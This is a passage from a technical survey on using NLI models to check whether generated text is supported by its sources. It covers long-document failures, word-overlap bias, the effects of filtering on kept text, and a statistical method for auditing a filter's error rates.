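Mujahid and colleagues looked for such general claims by measuring how much a summary sentence h resembles the source as a whole:

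similarity(h, D) = (1/n) × Σᵢ cos(h, dᵢ)

Here D is a source with n sentences, and cos(h, dᵢ) is the similarity between the embeddings of the claim h and source sentence dᵢ. A high value means the claim is somewhat similar to many source sentences. Claims were grouped by this value, and the groups' average scores were compared.

On legal text, checkers gave lower scores to claims that resembled more of the source, with the sharpest drops for AlignScore and BARTScore. Scores also fell on the stories, but less. On the science papers, many checkers instead gave these claims higher scores. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that this is because several papers on one topic repeat the same claim, so many passages directly support a general statement.

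The explanation is plausible, but the measure only approximates the spread of evidence. A sentence may resemble many others because it uses the document's common vocabulary, and nobody marked where the evidence for each claim was. The test also cannot distinguish whether the checker fails to combine evidence or the search retrieves the wrong three or four sentences out of hundreds of similar ones.

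*Verify with Caution* uses a more direct measure, based on ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the source. It calculates this share for the whole document and subtracts the highest share for any one chunk. If a claim has ten word pairs, and the document contains seven of them but the best chunk only four, the difference is 0.3, which suggests that the claim draws on more than one chunk.

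When the difference was above zero, splitting the document changed MiniCheck's verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of claims on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change always affected less than 5% of claims. When the difference was zero, verdicts changed for less than 10% of claims on 9 of 11 datasets. The model and the claims were the same in both settings, so splitting caused the rejections. This measure is easy to compute before filtering, but it will miss a heavily reworded claim that shares no word pairs with any of its evidence.

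### Long documents with human labels

LongSciVerify, by Bishop and colleagues, is one of the few collections that allow a comparison with human judgment on long sources. Clinicians and senior medical students judged three sentences from each summary of a medical paper from PubMed, and people with degrees in the physical sciences did the same for arXiv papers. Agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.76 for PubMed and 0.54 for arXiv.

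The table shows how well several measures agree with these readers, using Kendall's tau. The last column is for LongEval, an earlier set of 40 PubMed summaries.

| Measure | LongSciVerify, PubMed | LongSciVerify, arXiv | LongEval, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word pairs (ROUGE-2) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| FactCC | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| BARTScore, truncated source | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| BARTScore, retrieved passages | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

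FactCC, the classifier trained on altered news sentences, was of no use on these documents. BARTScore with retrieval did well on LongSciVerify, where readers saw only retrieved passages. On LongEval, which has 40 summaries, it was barely better than a count of shared word pairs, and that small lead could be due to chance. Bishop and colleagues warn that their measure and other leading ones favor summaries that copy from the source.

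Sentence-level labels show more clearly what a filter would do. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) compares eleven checkers on four collections of long-document summaries. For two of these collections, it reports how many sentences some of the checkers flagged and how many of the real errors were among them. The table shows the two error rates of a filter, calculated from these numbers. FineSurE prompts a language model to judge each sentence, explain the verdict and name the type of error. The MiniCheck rows use the 7-billion-parameter model with adjustments for the structure of the text.

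| Summaries | Checker | Unsupported sentences caught | Supported sentences rejected | Unsupported share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverSumm (10.2% unsupported) | AlignScore | 78% | 40% | 4.0% |
| | FineSurE | 90% | 36% | 1.8% |
| | MiniCheck, adjusted | 81% | 29% | 3.0% |
| UniSumEval (7.4% unsupported) | AlignScore | 39% | 15% | 5.4% |
| | FineSurE | 73% | 17% | 2.6% |
| | MiniCheck, adjusted | 65% | 19% | 3.4% |

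DiverSumm contains summaries that older summarizers produced from government reports and arXiv papers. AlignScore, which processes the source in chunks of about 350 tokens, would discard 40% of the supported sentences in these summaries. This is strong evidence that false rejects are common on long sources, and it does not depend on GPT-4o's rewording or on assuming that the summaries are sound.

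UniSumEval covers stories, medical papers, government reports, interviews and council meetings, with summaries by nine models from BART to GPT-4. AlignScore rejects fewer supported sentences on this collection but misses most of the errors. About three quarters or more of the sentences each checker flagged were in fact supported, mainly because few sentences in the collection are unsupported.

The checkers' scores matched human scores less closely as the summarizers improved. The correlation between AlignScore's summary scores and the human scores was 0.40 for summaries by older models, 0.30 for open language models and −0.04 for commercial ones. With GPT-4o as the checker, the correlations were 0.54, 0.43 and 0.02. Part of this decline is probably statistical. If nearly all summaries are almost free of errors, their human scores differ little, which tends to lower the correlation. But Zhong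 and Litman also found that the remaining errors were subtler, such as a wrong inference about a character's motives.

MiniCheck can recognize some errors in stories, despite the low scores for expert summaries. On LongEval's machine-written summaries of stories and medical papers, its sentence-level ROC-AUC was 95.1%, compared with 76.8% for AlignScore. These summaries contain many errors, some of them obvious, so the task was easier. Even so, a checker can rank sentences well while giving most supported ones a score below 0.5, and a lower threshold would then help.

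### Corrections and harmless edits

Rewording also causes problems for checkers on shorter texts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, developed the method that Mujahid and colleagues later adapted, and tested it on shorter texts. Unlike the later test, theirs included summaries with known errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. GPT-4 then made harmless edits to the summaries. A good checker should raise its score after a correction and leave it nearly unchanged after a paraphrase.

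Only GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate consistency, reliably distinguished corrections from harmless edits. SummaC-Conv's scores did not rise when people corrected errors, but they did change after harmless edits. AlignScore and UniEval responded to corrections but were also overly sensitive to harmless edits. Ramprasad and Wallace did not have people check GPT-4's edits, though they think few introduced errors.

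Their test also gives better evidence of trouble with negation. In one example, the original says an author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the edited version says the author did not realize the test was not on that day. The meaning is nearly the same, but such rewrites often lowered the scores from MiniCheck and UniEval. They had a smaller effect on GPT-4o-mini.

A language model used as a judge may err for a different reason, by relying on what it already knows instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles with a changed fact, along with one claim that matched the altered article and another that was true but unsupported. It scored the unsupported claim higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were unaltered. Such mistakes are rare but more likely with fiction, recently changed facts and sources that contain errors.

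### False claims in the source's own words

Chen and colleagues found an example of the opposite error in SALAD. The question was how seismologists tell natural earthquakes from those that people cause. According to the documents, explosions produce larger P waves (the fast waves that arrive first) relative to S waves than earthquakes do, and smaller surface waves relative to P waves. The generated answer reads, "Natural earthquakes generate larger P waves and smaller Surface waves compared to nuclear tests." This reverses the comparison, although 11 of the sentence's 14 words are in the documents.

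Chen and colleagues do not report how any NLI model scored this sentence, so it shows only what a filter has to catch. Of the 107 sentences whose labels they rechecked, 92 were real errors, which fall into these groups:

| Type of error | Documents answer the question | Documents do not answer it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 36 | 41 | 77 |
| Facts combined incorrectly | 6 | 9 | 15 |

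The published percentages are 72% for invented facts, 14% for incorrect combinations and 54% for documents that do not answer the question. They add up to more than 100% because the last group overlaps with the other two. The total includes the 15 mislabeled sentences for the first two percentages but not for the third.

Most errors were therefore additions, which a filter can catch because nothing in the source matches them. The earthquake sentence is one of the 15 incorrect combinations. These combinations made up 7 of the 17 errors by WebGPT, the most reliable of the three systems, but only 8 of the 75 errors by GPT-3.5 and Alpaca. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a system that stays closer to its documents makes fewer errors, with a larger share of them harder to detect.

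*Verify with Caution* tested Falke and colleagues' suspicion about shared words on five more recent checkers, including GPT-4-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. It sorted human-labeled claims by the share of their word pairs that occur in the source. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also rejected supported claims more often when overlap was low. Reliance on shared words would produce both patterns.

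Some of these errors may have other causes. A claim that copies most of its words from the source and changes one detail is harder to judge, even for a careful reader, and some claims may be wrongly labeled as unsupported.

Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict the human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They counted a claim as easy if the network was confident and right, and as hard if it was confident and wrong. All six checkers did worse on the hard claims, and the older ones, including SummaC-Conv, did much worse. Mislabeled claims probably exaggerate the gap, since a claim with the wrong label counts as hard if the network confidently predicts the right one.

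One story summary in Zhong and Litman's comparison contains an error of only a few words. The story opens with Starrett Blade, who hunts space pirates, trapped by the most feared of them, Devil Garrett. GPT-3.5's summary calls Blade "a space pirate". Only GPT-4o and one adjusted version of MiniCheck caught the error.

Words that add no claim can still raise a score. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries, and found "the document discusses". Adding this fragment, or a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document, raised average scores for SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did. In one handpicked case, AlignScore's score for a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. Language models often write such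 phrases even when nobody is trying to inflate the score, so it is worth removing them before scoring.

The DocNLI model may be especially prone to these false accepts because its training data contains near-copies, but no published test has measured its error rate on claims with high word overlap.

### Signs and remedies

The best-tested remedy for copied wording is requiring a language model to identify the error. On UniSumEval, FineSurE caught 84% of the sentences with a wrong name, number or subject, while AlignScore caught 46%. When the things were named correctly but the relation between them was wrong, FineSurE caught 67% and AlignScore 41%. The evidence for the other remedies is weaker, and some failures have no remedy.

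| Failure | Visible sign | Tested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The filter rejects a claim whose evidence is in several chunks | The source contains more of the claim's word pairs than any one chunk does | Reading the whole source lets MiniCheck accept more supported claims, but also more unsupported ones |
| The filter rejects a reworded or shortened claim | Low score and few shared word pairs | Simpler sentences raised AlignScore's average on legal text from 0.52 to 0.56, without human labels to confirm a gain in accuracy |
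| The filter accepts a false claim in copied words | High score, many shared word pairs, and a changed name, number or relation | A language model that names the type of error caught far more of these than AlignScore |
| A harmless negation lowers the score | The sentence has a "not" that the source lacks | GPT-4o-mini was less sensitive to such edits on short texts |
| An empty phrase raises the score | Wording such as "the document discusses" | GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed |
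| A language model judges by its own knowledge | The source is fiction, has changed recently or contradicts common belief | None |

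## What filtering does to the text that is kept

If a filter scores accurate paraphrases lower than copied sentences, the text it keeps should contain more copying, shorter sentences and safer claims than the unfiltered text. The size of this change depends on how the score is used. A user can score a text and leave it unchanged, drop sentences or training examples that score too low, pick the highest-scoring of several candidates, or train a generator to write text that scores high.

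Suppose the source supports every sentence a generator writes, and 60% of those sentences stay close to the source's wording while 40% reword it. A filter accepts 95% of the close sentences and 75% of the reworded ones.

- **Measuring** leaves the text alone but wrongly reports that 13% of it is unsupported.
- **Dropping** raises the share of close sentences from 60% to 66%.
- **Picking** the best of four candidates raises it to 97% if a close candidate always outscores a reworded one, since all four are reworded only 2.6% of the time.
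- **Training** could raise it to 100%, because the generator can stop rewording altogether.

When a filter drops text, the change in any property follows from

share in kept text − share in original text = fraction removed × (share in kept text − share in dropped text)

In the example, this is 0.13 × (65.5% − 23.1%), or 5.5 points. A filter that removes very little therefore cannot change the text much, even if its scores are very biased.

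### Measuring a text

In *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) added machine-written passages to a collection of web passages to make searches more successful. GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote the new passages either from memory or by rewriting relevant ones from the collection. The researchers measured a new passage's faithfulness to the collection as the percentage of its sentences that an NLI model from the TRUE project scored at 0.5 or higher.

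On one set of queries, with single relevant passages as premises, GPT-4's rewrites scored 96.7%, the passages it wrote from memory scored 61.7%, and existing relevant passages scored 54.6%. The lower score does not make the existing passages less reliable than the rewrites, because Zur and colleagues removed the existing passages from the evidence before scoring them, while the evidence for a rewrite included the passage it came from. The measure therefore favors text close to something already in the collection, and using it to filter passages would favor paraphrases over independent sources.

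The score depends as much on the choice of evidence as on the text. The score for passages GPT-4 wrote from memory rose from 61.7% to 92.0% when the premise could combine up to five evidence passages from a pool with about 1,000 more passages.

### Dropping sentences

In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) filtered generated statements for a test of whether language models prefer to cite English sources. They needed statements with correct citations, so they had OpenAI's o3 write short reports from web documents and checked each statement that had a single citation. They kept a statement only if at least two of three language models chose the cited document as the one that best supported it, and an NLI model found that the document entailed it. The language model check kept 90.35% of the statements and the NLI check 96.12%, which left 792. Human annotators largely agreed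 with the NLI verdicts.

By the formula above, the NLI check changed the share of statements with any given property by at most 3.9 percentage points. The kept statements averaged 33.7 words, compared with about 30 words per sentence in the full reports, so they were not unusually short.

*GOLFer* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) filters generated sentences by comparing passages with each other rather than with a source. To expand a search query, a small language model writes five passages that might answer it. An NLI model calculates how strongly the other four passages contradict each sentence, and GOLFer multiplies the average by a measure of the language model's uncertainty. It deletes the sentence if the result is above 0.8. An error that all five passages share can survive this check.

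Liu and Zhang judged GOLFer by its search results, which the NLI model does not score. On one set of queries, GOLFer raised the quality score of a keyword search's top ten results from 50.6 to 59.5 out of 100. An earlier method with the same language model reached 53.9. GOLFer also combines the passages with the query differently, so the filter may account for only part of the gain.

### Picking the best candidate

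Huang, Chan and Ji (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction*, use the DocNLI model to choose between corrections of a claim. Their system, ZeroFEC, works in five steps:

1. Extract every part of the claim that could be wrong, such as a name, a verb or a "not".
2. Write a question that has this part as its answer.
3. Answer the question from the evidence.
4. Turn the question and the new answer into a statement.
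5. Score all the statements and the original claim, and output the one with the highest score.

The score of a candidate S is

score(S) = DocNLI(evidence, S) + ROUGE-1(S, original claim)

ROUGE-1 measures word overlap between two texts on a scale of 0 to 1, and is used to keep the correction close to the original claim. For the claim that the series *Fuller House* won't air on Netflix, the selected correction was "Fuller House airs on Netflix", with a DocNLI score of 0.72 and a ROUGE-1 score of 0.71. The evidence describes the series as a Netflix original, so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would have rejected a clearly supported sentence. Picking the candidate with the highest score avoids this problem because the correct one only has to score higher than the others.

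Three graduate students judged whether the corrections were faithful to the evidence, for 100 claims about Wikipedia text (FEVER) and 40 biomedical claims (SciFact):

| System | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on examples of corrections | 50.9% | 61.0% |
| ZeroFEC | 79.7% | 41.3% |
| ZeroFEC, adapted to biomedical text | 83.5% | 62.8% |

ZeroFEC was 29 points better than T5 on FEVER, although T5 had been trained on 58,000 examples. On SciFact it was 20 points worse until Huang and colleagues further trained its question-answering and DocNLI models on biomedical questions. These results compare whole systems, so they do not measure how much the DocNLI score contributed. But when Huang and colleagues examined 50 wrong corrections on FEVER, they traced the vast majority to the DocNLI model's scoring.

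Mask-to-Correct+, which Santra and colleagues published in May 2026, still uses a DocNLI model. It masks parts of the claim that may be wrong, and a language model fills the gaps from retrieved passages. The system then picks the candidate with the highest value of

λ × DocNLI(evidence, S) + (1 − λ) × ROUGE-L(S, original claim)

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The full system repeats this with four search methods and takes a majority vote.

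The original claim is among the candidates and always has a ROUGE-L score of 1, so every correction starts at a disadvantage. This is why the false claim about *The Giver* won. The correct version had a ROUGE-L score of 0.767, so with equal weights its total was 0.88, against 0.99 for the false claim. It would have won only with λ above 0.91.

Another failure illustrates drift toward safe claims. The system changed "LinkedIn is based in Spain" to "LinkedIn is not based in Spain", which is correct but much less informative than "LinkedIn is based in the United States".

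### Filtering the training data

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of using one NLI model, an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on ANLI, to improve a summarizer. The experiments used XSum, a dataset in which the first sentence of each BBC article serves as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so a summarizer trained on XSum learns to invent details.

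The first method trained a summarizer only on the examples whose summaries the NLI model accepted, which were 60% of the data. The NLI model accepted 74.5% of this summarizer's output, compared with 63.9% without filtering. Human raters judged 31.3% of it fully supported, compared with 27.3% without filtering, but each human figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so this gain could be due to chance. The summaries became only one word shorter, and the share of their words that also occur in the article rose only from 68.9% to 69.2%.

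The filter may have helped so little because it kept too many bad examples. Raters found only 23.6% of XSum's own test summaries fully supported. If the same is true of the training data, at most 39% of the kept examples were fully supported, even if the filter kept every one that was.

Another method kept all the examples and added to each article a phrase stating whether the NLI model had accepted its summary. When the trained summarizer received the phrase for accepted summaries, the NLI model accepted 71.6% of its output. Raters did not judge these summaries.

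Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested whether such methods improve faithfulness only by increasing copying. They measured copying by coverage, the share of a summary's words that appear in the source, then split the training examples of Gigaword, a headline-writing dataset, into four groups by coverage and trained a separate BART language model on each. People judged 71.8% of headlines faithful for the model that copied least, and 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2% for the models that copied progressively more. These four models serve as a control because their training did not target errors.

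The last column of the table gives the estimated faithfulness of a control model with the same coverage, interpolated between the two nearest control models. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that are hardest for the summarizer to predict. DAE training ignores individual words that a factuality checker rejects.

| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Control with the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
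| BART trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation and DAE made the headlines more faithful, but no more faithful than those from a control model that copies as much. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from copying. The Gigaword figures only partly support this. Among the control models, an increase in copying as large as Loss Truncation's goes with a gain in faithfulness of less than 1 point, while Loss Truncation gained 3.8. A safer conclusion is that training on examples with more copying would have worked about as well as these methods. The differences from the control are small for a test with 200 articles and three judgments on each.

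The selector picks among candidates without increasing copying. Each of the four control models writes a headline, and a version of FactCC trained further on human judgments scores all four. Of the headlines that pass a threshold, the selector takes the one that copies least. Its headlines were about as faithful as those from BART trained on all the examples, and their coverage was 11.5 points lower. When human judgments replaced the FactCC scores, 98.0% of the selected headlines were faithful, with coverage of only 63.6%. Nearly every article therefore had at least one faithful candidate, and the selector was limited mainly by the checker's accuracy.

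### Training a generator on the score

In their second method, Roit and colleagues trained the summarizer by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. The summarizer writes a summary y, and the reward is

(1 − α) × log P(entailment | article, y) + α × log(π₀(y) / π(y))

The first term is the logarithm of the entailment score. In the second, π₀(y) is the probability that the original summarizer would write y, and π(y) is the current summarizer's probability. This term penalizes the current summarizer for moving far from the original, and a larger α strengthens the penalty.

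The table compares the results with those for filtered training data. The two trained versions differ in α and in how much randomness they used when generating summaries, so α does not explain the whole difference between their results.

| | Original | Filtered data | Reward, α = 0.2 | Reward, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the NLI model | 63.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Fully supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 31.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
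| Captures the main idea, according to raters | 61.6% | 61.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to raters | 35.0% | 34.3% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Words that are also in the article | 68.9% | 69.2% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

With the weaker penalty, the share of fully supported summaries doubled. The summaries also became four words shorter and took more of their words from the article. But raters found them more concise and better at capturing the main idea, so most of the missing words probably didn't matter to readers. Some of the increase in shared words must come from removing invented details, which was the purpose of the training. The summaries copied little verbatim, since the measure of the length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words.

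The drift toward safe claims was clearer. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose NLI verdict changed during training with α = 0.2, mostly from rejected to accepted. In 27 of them the summarizer had left out a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer. For example, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. Another summary no longer mentioned that the police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter. These edits avoid errors but remove details that a reader may need.

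When Roit and colleagues trained a smaller T5, with 220 million parameters, in the same way, its summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries, while the larger models' summaries changed only slightly in length.

### Why the filter cannot judge its own work

If a filter keeps only sentences that score at least 0.5, all of the kept text will pass a check by the same model with the same threshold, even if the scores were random. The check becomes less informative as selection gets stronger, because a larger share of the remaining errors are ones the model cannot detect.

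Roit and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of this effect. Let A be the share of summaries that the NLI model accepts and H the share that raters consider supported. Even if the model accepts every supported summary, it must also accept unsupported ones to reach A. The share of unsupported summaries that it accepts is therefore at least

(A − H) / (1 − H)

| Summarizer | Unsupported summaries that the NLI model accepts |
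|---|---|
| Original | at least 50% |
| Filtered data | at least 63% |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | at least 72% |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | at least 88% |

The last summarizer's error rate would be about 5% if measured with the NLI model, but the raters found 43%. The figures are approximate because the raters saw only 100 summaries from each system and were unanimous on support in only 60% of cases. They were also told to reject a summary for any slight deviation.

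Most of the remaining errors were small additions. By majority vote, the raters rejected 39 of the last summarizer's 100 summaries, and 28 of those had an added name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not mention his job. The NLI model had accepted most of these additions, so more training on its score would not remove them.

Using the filter's model to pick candidates creates the same problem. In another experiment, Zur and colleagues searched for passages to support Llama 2's answers, choosing either the top keyword search result or the passage with the highest NLI score among the top 50 results. Choosing by NLI score raised the share of passages that supported the answer, as judged by the NLI model, from 14.7% to 43.0%. The share that contained the correct answer rose from 22.1% to 36.4%. The improvement by this outside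 measure was real, but only half as large in percentage points. The two measures are not equivalent, since a passage can support a wrong answer.

A different automatic measure can give some warning that the NLI model's acceptance rate may overstate the improvement. Roit and colleagues also used Q², which compares answers to questions about the summary and the article. With filtered training data, Q² rose by only 1.9 points, while the NLI model's acceptance rate rose by 10.6.

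But an outside measure is useful only if it agrees with human judgments. Santra and colleagues judge Mask-to-Correct+ by SARI, which compares edits with a reference correction, and by BARTScore. When Huang and colleagues compared these measures with human judgments of faithfulness on FEVER, Kendall's tau was 0.38 for SARI and only 0.10 for BARTScore. FactCC had a tau of 0.23 on FEVER and −0.08 on the biomedical claims. A second NLI model may share the first one's weaknesses if their training data overlap. The DocNLI model and Roit and colleagues' NLI model, for example, were both trained on ANLI.

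## Auditing a filter on one's own data

Published accuracy figures may not hold for a team's own documents, and the filter's scores do not show how many of its decisions are wrong. Even a small team can check for both program faults and wrong decisions. It can find faults in the program by running test sentences with known answers, which takes minutes. It can then measure the error rates by manually comparing a sample of the filter's real decisions with the sources. Labeling 300 sentences takes five to ten hours at one or two minutes each.

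### Test sentences with known answers

The test sentences should go through the complete filter, including any chunking and retrieval, because many faults are in the code around the model. The examples use the notice about the Harrow Street library.

| Test | Example | Correct decision | Likely fault if the filter gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentence | "The council expects the work to take six weeks." | Accept | Swapped labels, premise and hypothesis in the wrong order, or a model without NLI training |
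| Reworded sentence | "Officials think the job will last about a month and a half." | Accept | Reliance on the source's wording |
| Changed number or name | "The council expects the work to take six months." | Reject | Reliance on shared words |
| Late evidence | A sentence copied from the last page of a long source | Accept | Truncation, or a search that misses the passage |
| Wrong document | The copied sentence, paired with a notice about a swimming pool | Reject | Swapped labels, or a model that ignores the source |

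If the filter rejects copied sentences and accepts them when they are paired with the wrong document, the labels are probably swapped. If it rejects both, the premise and hypothesis may be reversed, since one sentence cannot support a whole document. Nearly identical scores for every pair suggest that the model was not trained on NLI. To confirm truncation, a user can move a sentence from the end of the source to the start and score its copy again. If the score rises sharply, the filter was cutting off the end of the source.

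Twenty sets of these five tests, made from the team's own documents, are enough to distinguish program faults from model weaknesses. A program fault causes failures in nearly every set, while a weak model fails only on some of the reworded or altered sentences.

Changing only numbers would miss other errors. For FACTOR, Muhlgay and colleagues had a language model make small changes of five kinds: to a name, a verb, a circumstance such as a date or place, a pronoun, or a link between events. In the library notice, "Until the library reopens" could become "After the library reopens". Pronoun and link errors each made up less than 5% of the resulting benchmarks, so a team may need to write these by hand.

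A person should also read any machine-made changes. About 13% to 16% of the altered sentences in FACTOR contradicted themselves. A sentence in which a couple marries in 2010 and divorces in 2009 is a poor test, because a model can reject it without using the source.

### Which sentences to label

These tests cannot measure error rates because they use sentences chosen for their difficulty. To measure error rates, people need to label a random sample of real output, including sentences the filter rejected. Fan and colleagues checked 200 accepted facts, which put the precision between 74% and 85% with 95% confidence, but checking only accepted facts cannot show how many correct facts the filter threw away.

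A practical way to audit a filter is to divide the sentences into bands by score and randomly sample each band. In a hypothetical audit, the threshold is 0.5 and the filter has accepted 8,000 of 10,000 sentences.

| Score | Sentences | Labeled | Unsupported in the sample | Estimated unsupported in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 6,000 | 100 | 1 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2,000 | 80 | 6 | 150 |
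| 0.1 to 0.5 | 800 | 80 | 16 | 160 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 1,200 | 40 | 16 | 480 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 39 | 850 |

The last column scales the unsupported count in each sample to the size of its band. In the second row, 6 of 80 labeled sentences are unsupported, so the estimate for the band is 2,000 × 6/80 = 150. Without weighting, the estimated share of unsupported text would be 13% instead of 8.5%.

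"False-accept rate" can mean either the share of accepted sentences that are unsupported or the share of unsupported sentences that are accepted. Here, about 210 of the 8,000 accepted sentences are unsupported, so the first rate is 2.6%. Those 210 are 25% of all unsupported sentences, so the second rate is 25%, and the filter's specificity, the share of unsupported sentences it rejects, is 75%. Its recall on supported sentences, also called sensitivity, is 7,790 out of 9,150, or 85%.

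The extra labels near the threshold show the effect of moving it. Raising it to 0.9 would remove about 150 more unsupported sentences but also about 1,850 more supported ones, which is a poor trade-off for most uses.

Labeling too many examples near the threshold and too few in the high-scoring bands is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems. Each had 1,000 answers with human labels for whether the cited evidence supported them, and the researchers revealed 250 labels at a time. Sampling from ten score bands in proportion to their size worked well. For most systems, simple random sampling had 1.5 to 3 times the mean squared error of this method.

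Another approach is to label fewer answers in bands where the automatic checker's scores indicate high confidence. In tests, this lowered the error for 13 systems, by up to 50%, but raised it for the other six, by up to 72%. In the worst case, the rule cut one band's labels from 25 to 5 because the checker scored its answers at almost 1, but people found only 77% of them supported. A proportional sample is therefore the safer default, with extra labels near the threshold if the budget allows.

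The team should decide how many labels to collect in each band before looking at any of them. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used early labels to decide where to collect more, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Readers should see the whole source but not the filter's score or decision, which could influence them. The sample should also cover many documents, because errors in the same document often share a cause, which makes the usual formulas give too narrow a confidence interval. *Verify with Caution* recommends examining sentences with different amounts of word overlap with the source, since checkers make different mistakes when overlap is very high than when it is very low.

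The audit labels must also be separate from those used to set the threshold. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even adjusting the checker after reading the disagreements makes its error rate look too low.

### How uncertain the error rate is

Arawjo tested many ways to calculate intervals from small samples and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no labels. If a share r of n labeled sentences is unsupported, the 95% interval is

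(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the two accepted bands in the audit, this gives 0.2% to 5.4% and 3.5% to 15.4%. One way to combine them is to weight each band by its share w of the accepted text, here 0.75 and 0.25:

upper limit = R + √(Σ (w × (u − r))²)

R is the combined rate of 2.6%, u is each band's upper limit, and r is its observed rate. The lower limit works the same way, but with a minus sign and the distance from r down to each band's lower limit. The resulting interval is 1.4% to 6.5%. The simpler normal approximation gives 0.6% to 4.7%, which is too optimistic because it relies on a single error among 100 high-scoring sentences.

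That single error also affects the estimated specificity. If 5% of the top band were unsupported, a rate within its interval, the band would contain 300 unsupported sentences instead of 60. The filter would then catch 59% of unsupported sentences, not 75%.

Sometimes readers find no errors at all. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding none in n random accepted sentences is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on r of about 3/n:

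| Accepted sentences checked, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A sample of 30 with no errors is therefore weak evidence. The rule applies to a simple random sample of the accepted text. If only one band has no errors, its Wilson interval still has an upper limit above zero and can be used in the combined formula.

### Correcting a reported support rate

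The audit also shows that the filter's acceptance rate is a poor estimate of the support rate. The filter accepted 80% of the text, but about 91.5% was supported. If the error rates stay the same, the team can use them to correct the acceptance rate on later text, as in the earlier estimate of a base rate. The filter accepts some supported sentences and some unsupported ones, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

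and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 80% accepted, a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75, the estimate is 0.55/0.60, or 92%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers and add an interval. The variance of the estimate is approximately

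[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate in n new sentences and θ is the corrected rate. The sensitivity s comes from m₁ supported sentences, and the specificity c from m₀ unsupported ones.

The interval can be very wide. With 1,000 new sentences and a labeled sample of 100 supported and 100 unsupported sentences, the formula with small-sample adjustments gives an interval of 81% to 100%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of sensitivity, because most of the text is supported. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the labels unequally for this reason. Here, about 150 supported and 50 unsupported sentences would be best, but this raises the lower limit only to 82%.

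Labeling a sample of the new text often takes less work than the correction. To estimate the support rate within 5 points, the correction would need about 700 labels, even with 10,000 new sentences and a good division between the two kinds. Labeling a random sample of about 120 new sentences would be as precise. The correction saves work only if the team can reuse the same error rates for many batches.

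This applies beyond the example. Even when half the text is supported, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can do better than using the same number of labels directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models on human votes between chatbots, and none was accurate enough.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is zero for a filter that guesses at random. When it is small, the formula magnifies errors in the inputs. A 1-percentage-point error in the acceptance rate changes the result by 1.7 points when the denominator is 0.6 and by 10 points when it is 0.1.

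The estimate can also be impossible. It would be 108% if the example filter accepted 90% of a new batch. That filter has a sensitivity of 85%, so it should accept only about 85% of a batch even when all the text is supported. If it accepts 90% of a large batch, the old error rates no longer apply.

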